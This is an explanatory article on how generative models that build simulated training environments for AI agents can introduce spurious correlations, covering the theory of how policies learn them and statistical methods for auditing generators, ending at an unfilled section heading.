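# Spurious correlations from generative models in simulated training environments, and what agents learn from them

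## How training environments are generated, and what a spurious correlation in one is

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, such as steering through a scene or calling software tools. Developers increasingly train agents in simulations made by a second AI model, called the *environment generator*. For example, a video model might draw a street as the agent moves along it, or a language model might invent the customers and orders of a fictional shop. The generator's instructions specify a few facts about the simulated world, and the generator fills in the rest. Without being asked, it might give dishonest customers one sort of name and honest customers another. The simulation would then contain a *spurious correlation*, a statistical association that holds in training but not in deployment, and the agent may learn to act on it.

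A spurious correlation does harm only if the generator produces it, training carries it into the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour persists outside the simulation. Most published studies cover one of these steps at a time. Developers' instructions to their generators are relevant to the first step because they show how much is left to the generator, but they don't prove that it produces spurious correlations.

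### Agents, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from scored attempts at a task. At each step, the agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed so far. The *environment*, which is everything the agent acts on, then changes and returns a new observation. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. A number called the *reward* measures how good the result was, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions from high-reward episodes more likely.

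*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an environment into five parts: its possible states, the actions available to the agent, the observations the agent can receive, a transition function that determines what follows each action, and a reward function for each task. In the paper's training, the reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. The policy attempts each task 16 times, and the algorithm gives attempt *k* the score (R_k − R_mean) / σ, where R_k is the attempt's reward, and R_mean and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes actions from above-average attempts more probable and actions from below-average attempts less probable. The score doesn't depend on why an attempt succeeded, so a success for a bad reason counts as much as one for a good reason.

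### Three kinds of environment generator

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows an action, so it can stand in for the environment. Google DeepMind's Genie models do this in video. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that takes a text description and generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. The model has no underlying map or 3D model of the scene. If the user turns back towards a building, Genie 3 has to redraw it from earlier frames, and its visual memory reaches back about a minute. It generates what is around a corner only when the user turns that corner. DeepMind gave a version of SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings, goals to pursue in several of these worlds. Genie 3 received the agent's movements but not its goals.

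Google gave a small group of testers access to Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). It adds sound, and its human figures move more naturally and can hold a conversation. Users can also change the weather or add characters by typing while the simulation runs, which DeepMind had already demonstrated with Genie 3. The human figures matter most for spurious correlations, because the model now generates conduct together with faces, clothes and voices. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* also describes a robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, plans a task in steps and sends each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene renders. With Genie 3 and SIMA,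 a visual detail could become correlated with the right action only through the scene description and the agent's own movements. The captions add another route, because Genie 4 receives text about what the robot is supposed to do next and could draw the scene to match. Google DeepMind still lists agent training among Genie 4's future applications, so for now the model is better evidence of what a generator fills in than of what agents learn.

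Agent World Model instead has a language model write the environment in advance, as ordinary software. The process starts from the names of 100 popular websites, which GPT-5 expands into 1,000 short scenario descriptions. One example is "an online shopping platform", according to a plain-language account by the same team (Snowflake, *Agent World Model (AWM)*, 2026). For each scenario, GPT-5 invents ten user tasks, designs a database to support them, fills it with made-up records, writes the tools the agent uses to read and change those records, and writes code that checks whether a task succeeded. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The process costs about $57 per hundred samples.

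After GPT-5 writes an environment, every episode in it starts from the same initial database. An order that GPT-5 dated to a Sunday therefore has that date in all 16 attempts at a task, and any correlation between an order's date and what happens to the order is also the same in every attempt.

A third kind of generator uses a language model in place of the environment's software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia, in which the model makes up the environment turn by turn. Its prompt contains the rules of the task, an example conversation and the history so far. The model then writes what the agent sees next, which may be a tool's output, an error message or the customer's reply. When it writes the customer's reply, it is acting as a *user simulator*. At the end, the same model (OpenAI's o4-mini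 in these experiments) reads the history and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

In one of their examples, the simulator fills in missing data. The agent asks for the profile of an airline customer with the user name nina_cho_7712, which the reference conversation doesn't contain. The simulator's written reasoning draws on the reservation it already has and concludes that the other fields "can be filled with plausible data". The profile it returns includes an address in New York, a birth date in March 1990 and a "regular" membership. A membership level may well affect what an airline's agent should do for a customer, while a birth date seldom does. One such record is harmless, but thousands would be a concern if the model tends to pair certain memberships with certain names. Li and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that their simulation may introduce "distributional bias" relative to real deployments.

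### How much a short prompt leaves open

Google DeepMind publishes the prompts behind its sample worlds for Genie 4. One of them reads, "Environment: Royal Opera House show has just finished. Character: A member of the audience." This specifies a building, a moment and a role. The generator has to fill in the character's age, sex, dress and company, whether the scene opens in the auditorium or on the street, the time of day and the weather. It also has to supply a face, clothes, a voice and something to do for each of the other people leaving the show.

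Each of these decisions is an *unprompted choice*, a detail that the generator adds without being instructed to. Most of them do not matter to an agent individually, but it matters which ones occur together. If the people who push towards the exit mostly wear dark coats and the people who wait mostly wear light ones, then clothing is correlated with behaviour in the simulation, and nothing in the fourteen words would have prevented this.

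Longer prompts help only to a limited extent. Another of Google DeepMind's prompts, for an illustrated city street, includes the instruction "Not all cars should be taxis", presumably because the writer had seen or expected a street full of taxis. It also says that people should vary in clothing, age and role. These instructions widen the range of each variable separately but don't specify which people do what. Similarly, when GPT-5 fills a database in Agent World Model, it is told to include "temporal diversity" (records from different dates and times) and "status variations" such as pending and completed. It is given no rule for which dates should go with which statuses, so a database could meet both requirements even if every pending order were placed in the evening.

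Wang and colleagues check their environments for variety by comparing the scenario descriptions, database designs, tool lists and code, and find little duplication. They don't compare the invented records, so a correlation between dates and statuses could appear in every database without lowering any of the variety scores.

*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) warns users of Google's public version of Genie 3 that worlds may depart from the prompt or from real physics. Both Genie 3 and Genie 4 often produce legible writing only when the world description contains it. A sign that would tell a real visitor what a shop sells may therefore be illegible in the simulation, leaving an agent to judge by colour and layout.

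### What makes a correlation spurious

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious correlation for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. Each training example has an input, a correct label and an attribute that does not reliably predict the label. The spurious correlation is the association between the label and that attribute in the training data. In one of the survey's examples, networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied instead on metal tokens visible in scans from different hospitals.

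For an agent, a behaviour or an outcome takes the place of the label. Let A be an *attribute*, a feature of a person, object or scene that should not decide the right action, such as a name or a colour, and let B be a behaviour, such as fraud. The correlation is spurious in the plainest case when two conditions hold:

- in training, P(B given A) differs from P(B given not A);
- where the agent works, the two probabilities are equal.

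In less clear-cut cases, the gap also exists in the real world but is much smaller than in training, or is reversed. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation instead of the feature that matters. Checking the second condition requires a *reference distribution*, the real-world frequencies to compare with the generator's output.

The second condition also separates spurious correlations from true ones. If fraudulent orders really do come disproportionately from new accounts, a generator that reproduces this pattern is accurate, and a policy that considers account age is using good evidence. No one can tell from the simulation alone whether a correlation is spurious. The answer can also depend on where the policy is used, since a pattern that holds at one retailer may be absent at another. Whether an agent should act on a true correlation, such as one involving customers'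 names, is a question of law and ethics.

Random noise is harder to distinguish from a spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues count it among the causes of spurious correlation, and in a small dataset the two do look the same. Agent World Model's databases average about seven records per table. Imagine a table of seven orders, three placed on a weekend and two cancelled. If the generator cancelled orders regardless of the day, both cancellations would fall on weekend orders in one table out of seven (3/7 × 2/6), and anyone who saw only that table might suspect a pattern. Over a thousand such tables, the pattern would disappear, because about three in seven cancelled orders would be weekend orders, the same share as among all orders. If the generator tended to cancel weekend orders, more data would make the correlation clearer. The distinction has a practical limit, because a policy that trains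 long enough on a handful of environments can learn their noise as well.

A faulty reward is a different defect from a spurious correlation, because it rewards the wrong outcome whatever the scene looks like. Agent World Model contains a mild case. Its training ends an episode with a penalty of −1 when the agent breaks certain formatting rules, one of which requires at least one successful tool call in any multi-turn episode, beyond the opening request for a list of tools. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reward, which always encourages tool use and penalises refusals, is why their 8-billion-parameter model's score on the hallucination part of a standard tool-use test fell from 76.4 before training to 70.8 after. Shuffling the names and dates in the databases would not fix that. With a spurious correlation, the reward may be entirely correct. It can favour refusing fraud and honouring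 honest claims, while the policy earns it with a rule that works only in the simulation. Simia's design could combine the two problems, because the same model writes the customers and assigns the reward, so one of its habits could affect both.

### An invented example: refunds at night

The following example and its numbers are invented. A language model writes 1,000 refund requests, 200 fraudulent and 800 honest, to train an agent that must approve or refuse them. The model's instructions do not mention the time of day, but it dates 160 of the fraudulent requests (80%) and 80 of the honest ones (10%) at night. Among real requests, fraud is just as common, at one-fifth of the total, but 20% of each kind arrive at night.

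| | Frauds at night | Honest requests at night | All requests at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated requests | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 240 |
| Reality, per 1,000 requests | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 200 |

Of the 240 generated requests made at night, 160 (67%) are fraudulent, compared with 40 of 200 (20%) in reality.

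## Theory: when a policy learns the generator's correlations

In the refund example, a night-time request is a sign of fraud in the simulation but not in reality. An agent rewarded on the generated requests therefore has a reason to use the time of a request. A short calculation gives how much it should rely on the time in the simulation, and how much performance it loses elsewhere as a result.

### The generator as a probability distribution

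Let P_gen(a | c) be the probability that the generator adds attribute *a* when the requested content is *c*, and let P_ref(a | c) be the probability of *a* given *c* in the reference distribution. In the example, *a* is the time of day and *c* is whether the request is honest or fraudulent. P_gen(night | fraud) is 0.8 and P_ref(night | fraud) is 0.2. P_gen(night | honest) is 0.1 and P_ref(night | honest) is 0.2.

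The agent trains on a sample of *n* frauds, of which a share *f* come at night. The sample differs from reality by

f − P_ref = (f − P_gen) + (P_gen − P_ref).

The term f − P_gen is sampling noise. Its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, from about 2.8 percentage points with 200 frauds to 0.28 with 20,000. The term P_gen − P_ref does not depend on *n*, so it stays at 60 points however many requests the developer generates from the same prompt. Rewording the prompt changes *c*, which may shrink the difference or move it to another attribute.

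A developer who compared one attribute at a time would miss most of the problem, because night requests make up 24% of the generated set overall and 20% in reality.

Causal notation makes the error more precise. P(fraud | night) is the share of frauds among requests that arrive at night, and P(fraud | do(night)) is the share if someone moved every request to the night. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with scurvy, comparing the health of sailors who happened to eat fruit with the health of a crew whose captain makes everyone eat it. Moving a real refund request to midnight would not make it fraudulent. In the simulation, whether the hour affects fraud depends on the order in which the language model writes the details. If it settles on fraud and then picks an hour, P(fraud | do(night)) is still 0.2, although P(fraud | night) is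 0.67. If it writes the hour before the customer's story, the hour can influence the story. The correlation is then causal inside the simulation, and a test for causation run only there would not flag it as spurious.

### The best policy in the simulation

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and can run a check that reveals the truth but reduces the reward by 0.1. Checking a request then yields 0.9. If *p* is the probability of fraud given what the agent can see, approving without a check yields 1 − *p* on average, so it beats checking when *p* is below 0.1.

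In the simulation, *p* is 160/240, or 0.67, at night, so the agent should check. During the day it is 40/760, or about 0.05, and the agent does better to approve without checking. The best policy therefore checks only the night requests. It earns 0.9 on each of those 240, 1 on each of the 720 honest daytime requests and nothing on the 40 daytime frauds, an average of 0.936 per request.

Among real requests, *p* is 0.2 at every hour, so the best policy is to check every request. The trained policy still approves all 800 daytime requests, including 160 of the 200 frauds.

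| Policy | Average reward in simulation | Average reward outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every request | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Check at night, approve by day | 0.936 | 0.820 | 0.116 |
| Refuse at night, approve by day, never check | 0.880 | 0.680 | 0.200 |
| Approve everything | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |

The agent learned the best policy for the simulation, which includes not checking requests at certain hours. In the real world, that policy does little better than approving everything, because most frauds arrive during those hours. A developer who chose between policies by their simulation scores would pick it over the one that checks every request.

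The harm depends on the price of the check. If checking were free, the agent would check everything in both worlds and the generator's bias would do no harm. Even at a price of 0.05, the daytime check would be barely worth paying for. Deng and colleagues list partial observability, where the agent cannot see everything that matters, among the conditions that expose agents to spurious correlations. In this example the agent could remove the uncertainty by checking, but it earns more reward in the simulation by saving the money.

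The correlation also has to be strong enough to change the best policy. If 10% of honest requests come at night, skipping the check on daytime requests is better only when more than 60% of frauds come at night. At 50%, time of day still predicts fraud, but the best policy checks every request. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that standard agents exploit any feature correlated with reward, but that claim is too strong for this case.

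Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a threshold in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual questions, where web search helps, and on maths problems, where it doesn't. They attached an irrelevant formatting instruction mainly to the factual questions. When at least 80% of the training examples with the instruction were factual, adding it to a maths problem raised the rate of needless searches by 8 to 22 percentage points. At 70% and below, the effect was about 2 points at most. The researchers ran each condition only once. Searches carried no penalty, so a search penalty can't explain where the threshold lies.

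All of this applies to the best policy. A real training run may not reach it, or may find a cruder rule, such as refusing everything at night. The calculation shows that the simulation rewards a shortcut, but finding out whether an agent takes it requires an experiment.

### A limit on the gap between simulation and reality

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the refund example there are four kinds of request:

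| | Simulation | Reality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, night | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fraud, day | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Honest, night | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Honest, day | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20. If a policy's rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average reward in the two worlds can differ by at most this distance:

|V_gen(π) − V_ref(π)| ≤ 0.20,

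where V is the average reward of policy π. The policy that checks at night has a gap of 0.116, well inside the limit. The policy that goes by the clock and never checks reaches 0.20 exactly, because it is right in precisely the two cases that the generator produces too often. Checking everything has no gap at all. The distance is a property of the generator, and the policy determines how much of it turns into lost reward.

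The limit requires that the policy and the reward rule be the same in both worlds, that the rewards have a known range, and that the reference distribution be known. The distance must also cover every attribute the policy uses, because merging categories can only hide differences. If the generator also gave frauds a certain kind of name, the true distance could be larger than 0.20, and the figure above would not limit the losses of a policy that read names.

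A related argument limits how much an agent loses by training in the simulation instead of in reality. Let π_gen be the best policy in the simulation and π_ref the best in reality. The loss splits into three parts:

V_ref(π_ref) − V_ref(π_gen) = [V_ref(π_ref) − V_gen(π_ref)] + [V_gen(π_ref) − V_gen(π_gen)] + [V_gen(π_gen) − V_ref(π_gen)].

With the refund numbers, the decomposition gives 0.08 = 0 − 0.036 + 0.116. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π_gen is the best policy in the simulation. Each outer bracket compares one policy across the two worlds, so neither can exceed the limit of 0.20, and the loss is at most 0.40. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses this decomposition for episodes of H steps and bounds the loss at 2H²ε, where ε is the simulator's error at each step. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) applies the same decomposition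 to its own setting.

The guarantee weakens quickly over many steps. The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The gap is then at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance per step. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, but no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the limit exceeds any possible gap once the generator misplaces about half a percent of probability per step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces some of this looseness to the original proof, which in effect lets the simulator misplace the same amount of probability afresh at every step. For a long agent task, a large theoretical limit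 is weak evidence of a large real gap.

The average in these results is taken over the situations the policy visits, as the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes explicit. A generator can be accurate across most of a simulated shop but wrong in the one area where the agent spends its time. As training changes the policy, the agent visits different situations, so different generator errors count toward the average.

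A spurious correlation can do more harm to an agent that trains on a learned world model than to one that trains only on real experience. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares three agents in a small environment with two state variables, X and Z, where Z correlates with reward but has no effect on it. One agent learned directly from experience. Another also trained on imagined episodes from its own world model, and a third did the same with a model that represented cause and effect. When conditions were far from those of training, the agent with the ordinary world model performed worst. Its policy and its model's reward predictions both relied on Z, so each imagined episode repeated the mistake. The environment is tiny, but the same problem can arise whenever a model learns a spurious correlation and a policy trains on the model's output.

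### Policy confounding: correlations from the agent's own behaviour

Outside the simulation, the refund agent checks for fraud only at night, so all 40 frauds it catches happen at night. Its records would suggest that fraud never happens by day. If the agent consults those records later, it will find evidence for its shortcut that its own behaviour created. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes this feedback in language-model agents with long-term memory, where acting once on a spurious correlation affects what the agent later retrieves to justify doing so again.

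An agent's behaviour can create a correlation in an environment that had none. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023). In one of their environments, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it needs to. Once it has learned short routes, it goes along the top after green and along the bottom after purple. From then on, its location alone predicts the correct goal, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

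The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. Its average return fell because it could no longer pick the right goal. The agent slid only to places it could have reached in the original maze, so Suau and colleagues call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory* generalisation, meaning that the policy breaks down away from its usual path in an otherwise familiar environment.

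In their definition, Φ(s) is the part of situation *s* that the policy uses. Policy π confounds it if

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

for some situation and action *a*, or if the same inequality holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the agent's own behaviour leads to. The right side covers every situation with the same Φ(s), including those the agent never visits. When the trained agent arrives at the green goal, it always earns 1. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, it might earn 1 or −1.

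To confirm the explanation, the researchers swapped the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper route, so the agent had learned to use the signal there. After 100,000 steps, the swap had an effect only at the start, so the agent had since learned to ignore the signal elsewhere.

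The training method made a large difference. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's episodes, did progressively worse in the altered versions of three small grid environments after it settled on a path. DQN, which also learns from a store of older experiences, kept doing well when the store held 100,000 of them, but not when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze. Random actions did not help in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must collect a key before opening a door.

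Suau (2025) explains in *Breaking Habits* why agents so easily ignore the key. An agent that moves at random already has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the last cell before the door. An agent that makes the best move 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the time, so it almost never practises the case without the key. If training weights each action by its expected return, moving right scores 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the rare failure has almost no effect on training. Training can instead use the *advantage*, which is the expected return minus the average for that location. Moving right then scores 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, which gives the rare case far more weight.

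Agents that trained on advantages did well both on and off their usual path in all three environments. The benefit disappeared when the algorithm rescaled the advantages within each batch, which most PPO implementations do. Wang and colleagues also divide by a standard deviation to compute the score in Agent World Model, but they do so within a group of attempts at the same task. Suau did not test that method. All three of his environments were built to expose the problem, and he draws no conclusion about complex environments.

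Policy confounding matters for generated environments because it does not require a biased generator. In other experiments, such as those of Ding and colleagues or the game CoinRun, the correlation is in the environment before the agent acts. With policy confounding, the correlation exists only along the agent's path, so comparing the generator's output with reality would not reveal it. Repetition encourages policy confounding, which Suau and colleagues connect to earlier findings that agents in predictable games can memorise sequences of moves, or steer by a timer or background clouds that happen to track their progress. Environments that restart from an identical database, as Agent World Model's do, provide some of the same predictability, although no experiment discussed here tests whether language-model agents form such habits in them.

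### How adaptive curricula shift the odds

Developers can also use an *adaptive curriculum*, changing the mix of environments during training to suit the agent's progress. *GenEnv* (2025) describes one in which a language model writes new tasks based on the agent's recent performance, aiming for a set level of difficulty. Such a curriculum can speed up learning, but by design it departs from real-world frequencies.

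Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this departure *curriculum-induced covariate shift* and work out when it does harm. Let θ be a hidden feature of the environment, such as ice on the road, and let τ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. The value of a policy is an average over the possibilities,

V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ).

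If τ reveals θ, only one term remains, and it no longer matters how often the curriculum chose that θ. If θ is still uncertain, the agent has to rely on the probabilities of its possible values, which the curriculum has changed. Jiang and colleagues call such features *aleatoric*, and include features that the agent could discover only at a high cost. The refund example belongs here, since a free check would reveal the fraud and make the shift harmless.

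In their simplest experiment, the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time. A correct apple gives a reward of 3 and a correct banana gives 10, so always choosing the banana averages 3.0 and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. A curriculum that favoured levels with high regret (a large shortfall from the best possible return) kept switching the correct fruit to the one the agent wasn't choosing. The agent never settled on the banana and did worse than one trained on randomly drawn levels. When the researchers let the curriculum choose the rooms but drew the fruit from its true distribution, the agent solved more complex levels than either of the other two. They call this fix *naive grounding*.

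Naive grounding prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice with rare hazards. Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR to keep that practice. The curriculum still picks an unusually icy racetrack. At each step, though, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the ice on the road ahead according to the true odds, given the ice so far. The agent learns from what happens in the second simulator, so it encounters icy situations more often than usual but learns to expect a realistic amount of ice ahead in each one.

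They tested this on Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice, using ten training runs per method. On average, about 6% of the road was icy under the true distribution.

| Ice on the road | Random tracks | Adaptive curriculum | Curriculum with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The uncorrected curriculum had the lowest average return in every row. Its gap to random tracks under the true distribution is uncertain, since both averages have standard errors above 20, but its gap to the grounded methods is clearer. The curriculum showed the agent too little ice, probably because fast, ice-free tracks offer higher returns and so more regret. This was a surprise, because when the researchers introduced the problem, they worried that a curriculum would show too much ice and make the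 agent timid.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, which environments written as ordinary software can do. It also needs the true distribution of the hidden feature. A developer who has this reference distribution can often correct the generator directly, for example by reweighting its output or assigning attributes at random.

A curriculum could also weaken a generator's correlation. If the refund agent misses daytime frauds, a generator set to produce difficult tasks might write more of them, which would weaken the link between fraud and night. It could then overshoot and link fraud to daytime instead, much as the fruit curriculum kept switching which fruit it favored. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the curriculum can produce every situation that occurs in reality. That assumption fails if the generator never writes a daytime fraud, because reordering its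 tasks cannot add one.

### Whether varied environments remove shortcuts

Researchers often hope that an agent will drop its shortcuts if it trains in enough different environments, and *invariance methods* turn this idea into an algorithm. The best-known method, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), divides the training data into environments and looks for features that support the same prediction rule in all of them. In the paper's example, cows appear mostly on green pasture, but how often varies between datasets. A rule based on the background would need adjusting for each dataset, so the method discards it and keeps the cow's shape, which predicts equally well in all of them.

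The algorithm minimises, over all the training environments *e*,

Σ [R_e + λ‖∇R_e‖²],

where R_e is the prediction error in environment *e*. The gradient ∇R_e measures how much that environment alone would gain from adjusting the shared prediction rule, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If one rule is already the best for every environment, all the gradients are zero.

Suppose one language model writes a thousand online shops, each with its own products, customers and software, and in every shop it sets 80% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones at night. P(fraud | night) is then 0.67 in every shop. The same rule based on time of day suits them all, so the penalty is zero for any λ and the method keeps the rule as a stable feature. Sampling noise would make the figure vary between shops, but around 0.67 rather than the true 0.20. If some shops came from a source with real frequencies,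 the figure would differ between shops and the penalty would start to count against the rule.

The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of protection against a spurious correlation, because the correlation itself has to change between them. Layouts can vary endlessly while the correlation stays fixed, as in CoinRun, where every training level puts the coin at the far end. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this requirement explicitly and meets it by deliberately building training sets in which the shortcuts differ in strength. Developers can do this only for correlations they already suspect. Using several generators might vary a correlation that nobody has identified, provided the generators don't share the same bias.

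Even with suitable variation, the guarantees are limited. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which the method selects an invariant rule that does worse in new environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites evidence that ordinary training did as well as any other method on many problems of this kind. These results concern classifiers, which don't influence their data. Because agents do, an invariance method for them would also have to handle policy confounding, where the same habit could produce the same correlation in every environment.

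*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that training environments alone cannot show how badly a rule will do in the worst environment left out of training. The refund agent's training left out the real shop, where checking a sample of daytime requests would expose the problem. If 20% of real daytime requests are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 would contain about ten frauds, compared with two or three at the simulation's rate.

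## Audits: what generators add without being asked

A developer can look for spurious correlations before training any agent by generating thousands of simulated customers, patients or companies and counting which details occur together. This *audit* can find correlations in the generator's output, which are the first step towards a shortcut, but it gives no evidence on whether a policy will act on them.

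### How an audit works

The auditor runs a neutral prompt many times, asking for some content but leaving the attributes of interest unspecified. In the refund example, one prompt would ask for a fraudulent request and another for an honest one, and neither would mention the time of day. The auditor then labels the attributes and behaviours in each sample, counts how often they occur together and compares the results with a reference distribution.

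Medical cases suit this method because epidemiologists have measured who gets which disease. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Sorich, 2026) evaluated 36,000 cases written by two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The cases covered 18 conditions in a US population. Each model ran ten wordings of the prompt 100 times per condition, to guard against a result that depended on one wording. Misrepresentation is a group's share of the generated patients minus the published US estimate. For instance, if women made up 90% of the generated cases of a disease and 75% of the real ones, the figure would be +15 points. The method comes from an earlier audit of GPT-4, whose cases consistently stereotyped who has which disease.

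*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes a similar audit of three Chinese models, with 9,000 cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. Each prompt requires the model to state the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, without specifying the values. The resulting table is complete, but it includes details that the model might otherwise have left out, and an agent can't learn a correlation from an income that never appears in the simulation. An audit is therefore most informative when its prompt matches the developer's prompt for building the environment.

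With a neutral prompt, the generator chooses both the attributes and the behaviours. In a *factorial design*, the auditor assigns every combination of attributes equally often, so rare groups get as many samples as common ones, and records only the behaviours that the generator adds. This measures P(behaviour | do(attribute)) inside the generator, but it can't measure how often the generator would produce each group from a neutral prompt.

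Labelling can also introduce errors, especially when a language model does it. If the model's input includes the customer's name when it labels a request as rude or not, its associations with the name can create a correlation in the labels that isn't in the text. Hiding names while labelling behaviour prevents this, and comparing the results with human labels shows how much error remains.

Outside medicine, the reference distribution is often the hardest part to obtain. Criminal convictions depend on policing as well as on crime, and a retailer's fraud records include only detected fraud. It isn't clear what the real frequencies would be for the villain of a short story. An auditor can still report that a model gives dishonest characters a certain kind of name, but calling the correlation spurious requires a separate argument about the setting in which the agent will be used.

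### The problem of testing thousands of pairs

An auditor who tracks 50 attributes and 100 behaviours has 5,000 pairs to test. A statistical test at the 5% level flags one in twenty of the pairs that have no real association, so the audit would produce about 250 false alarms even if the generator had no associations.

Suppose instead that 50 of the pairs are truly associated and that the test detects 80% of them. The auditor would then have 40 correct flags and about 248 false ones, so 86% of the list would be wrong. Publishing the most striking entries would make the problem worse, because someone can usually invent a plausible explanation for any of them afterwards.

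The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair is then tested at the 0.001% level, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit is at most 5%. The correction requires a larger sample. If a generator dates 25% of frauds and 20% of honest requests at night, and frauds make up one-fifth of the total, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,300 requests at the 5% level and about 11,500 at the corrected level. With 1,000 requests, the auditor would easily detect the difference in the original refund example, 80% against 10%, at either level.

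Auditors of generators can also easily make more data from the same source, which most researchers can't do. They can screen all 5,000 pairs at the 5% level, then generate fresh samples and retest only the flagged pairs. Of the 250 false alarms, about six would appear again in the same direction.

Large samples create the opposite problem. With a million requests, a difference of half a percentage point would be statistically significant even after the correction, but it would rarely change what an agent should do. In the refund example, skipping the daytime check became worthwhile only when the generator dated more than 60% of frauds at night. An audit should therefore report the size of each difference, so that a developer who knows the rewards can work out whether it matters.

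### Predicting the outcome from the attributes alone

Testing features against the label one at a time misses those that predict it only in combination. Suppose fraudulent requests arrive on weekend nights and weekday mornings, and honest requests arrive on weekend mornings and weekday nights, all in equal numbers. Neither the day nor the hour predicts fraud by itself, but together they predict it perfectly.

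A *partial-input test* uses all the attributes at once. The auditor removes the content that should decide the outcome, trains a classifier to predict the outcome from the remaining attributes, and tests it on generated samples it hasn't seen. If the classifier does better than always guessing the most common outcome, the attributes carry information about the outcome.

In the refund example, guessing "honest" every time is right for 80% of requests, in the simulation and in reality. A classifier given the hour can guess "fraud" at night and "honest" by day, which raises its accuracy to 88% on generated requests but doesn't help on real ones. The policy that refuses at night and approves by day makes the same guesses, so it earned an average reward of 0.88 in the simulation. In simple cases like this, the test measures how much reward an agent could earn without reading the request.

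Researchers applied the idea to human-written text before they applied it to model-generated text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined a large collection of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A simple classifier given only the second sentence chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. It could do this because paid workers had written each second sentence to fit a requested label, and their writing habits differed by label.

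A high score doesn't prove that a correlation is spurious, because some attributes, such as account age, also predict real fraud. The auditor needs to run the same test on real data and compare the scores. To find which attribute is responsible, the auditor can retrain the classifier with one attribute missing at a time, although if two attributes carry the same information, removing only one may not lower the score.

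A low score is weak evidence that the data are safe. The classifier may be too simple, or the auditor may have left the relevant attribute off the list. Some shortcuts also combine an attribute with a detail of the content. If night-time requests were fraudulent when they involved phones but honest when they involved shoes, a classifier that couldn't see the product might find nothing, but a policy that could see it could still learn the rule.

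### Simulated patients and their stereotypes

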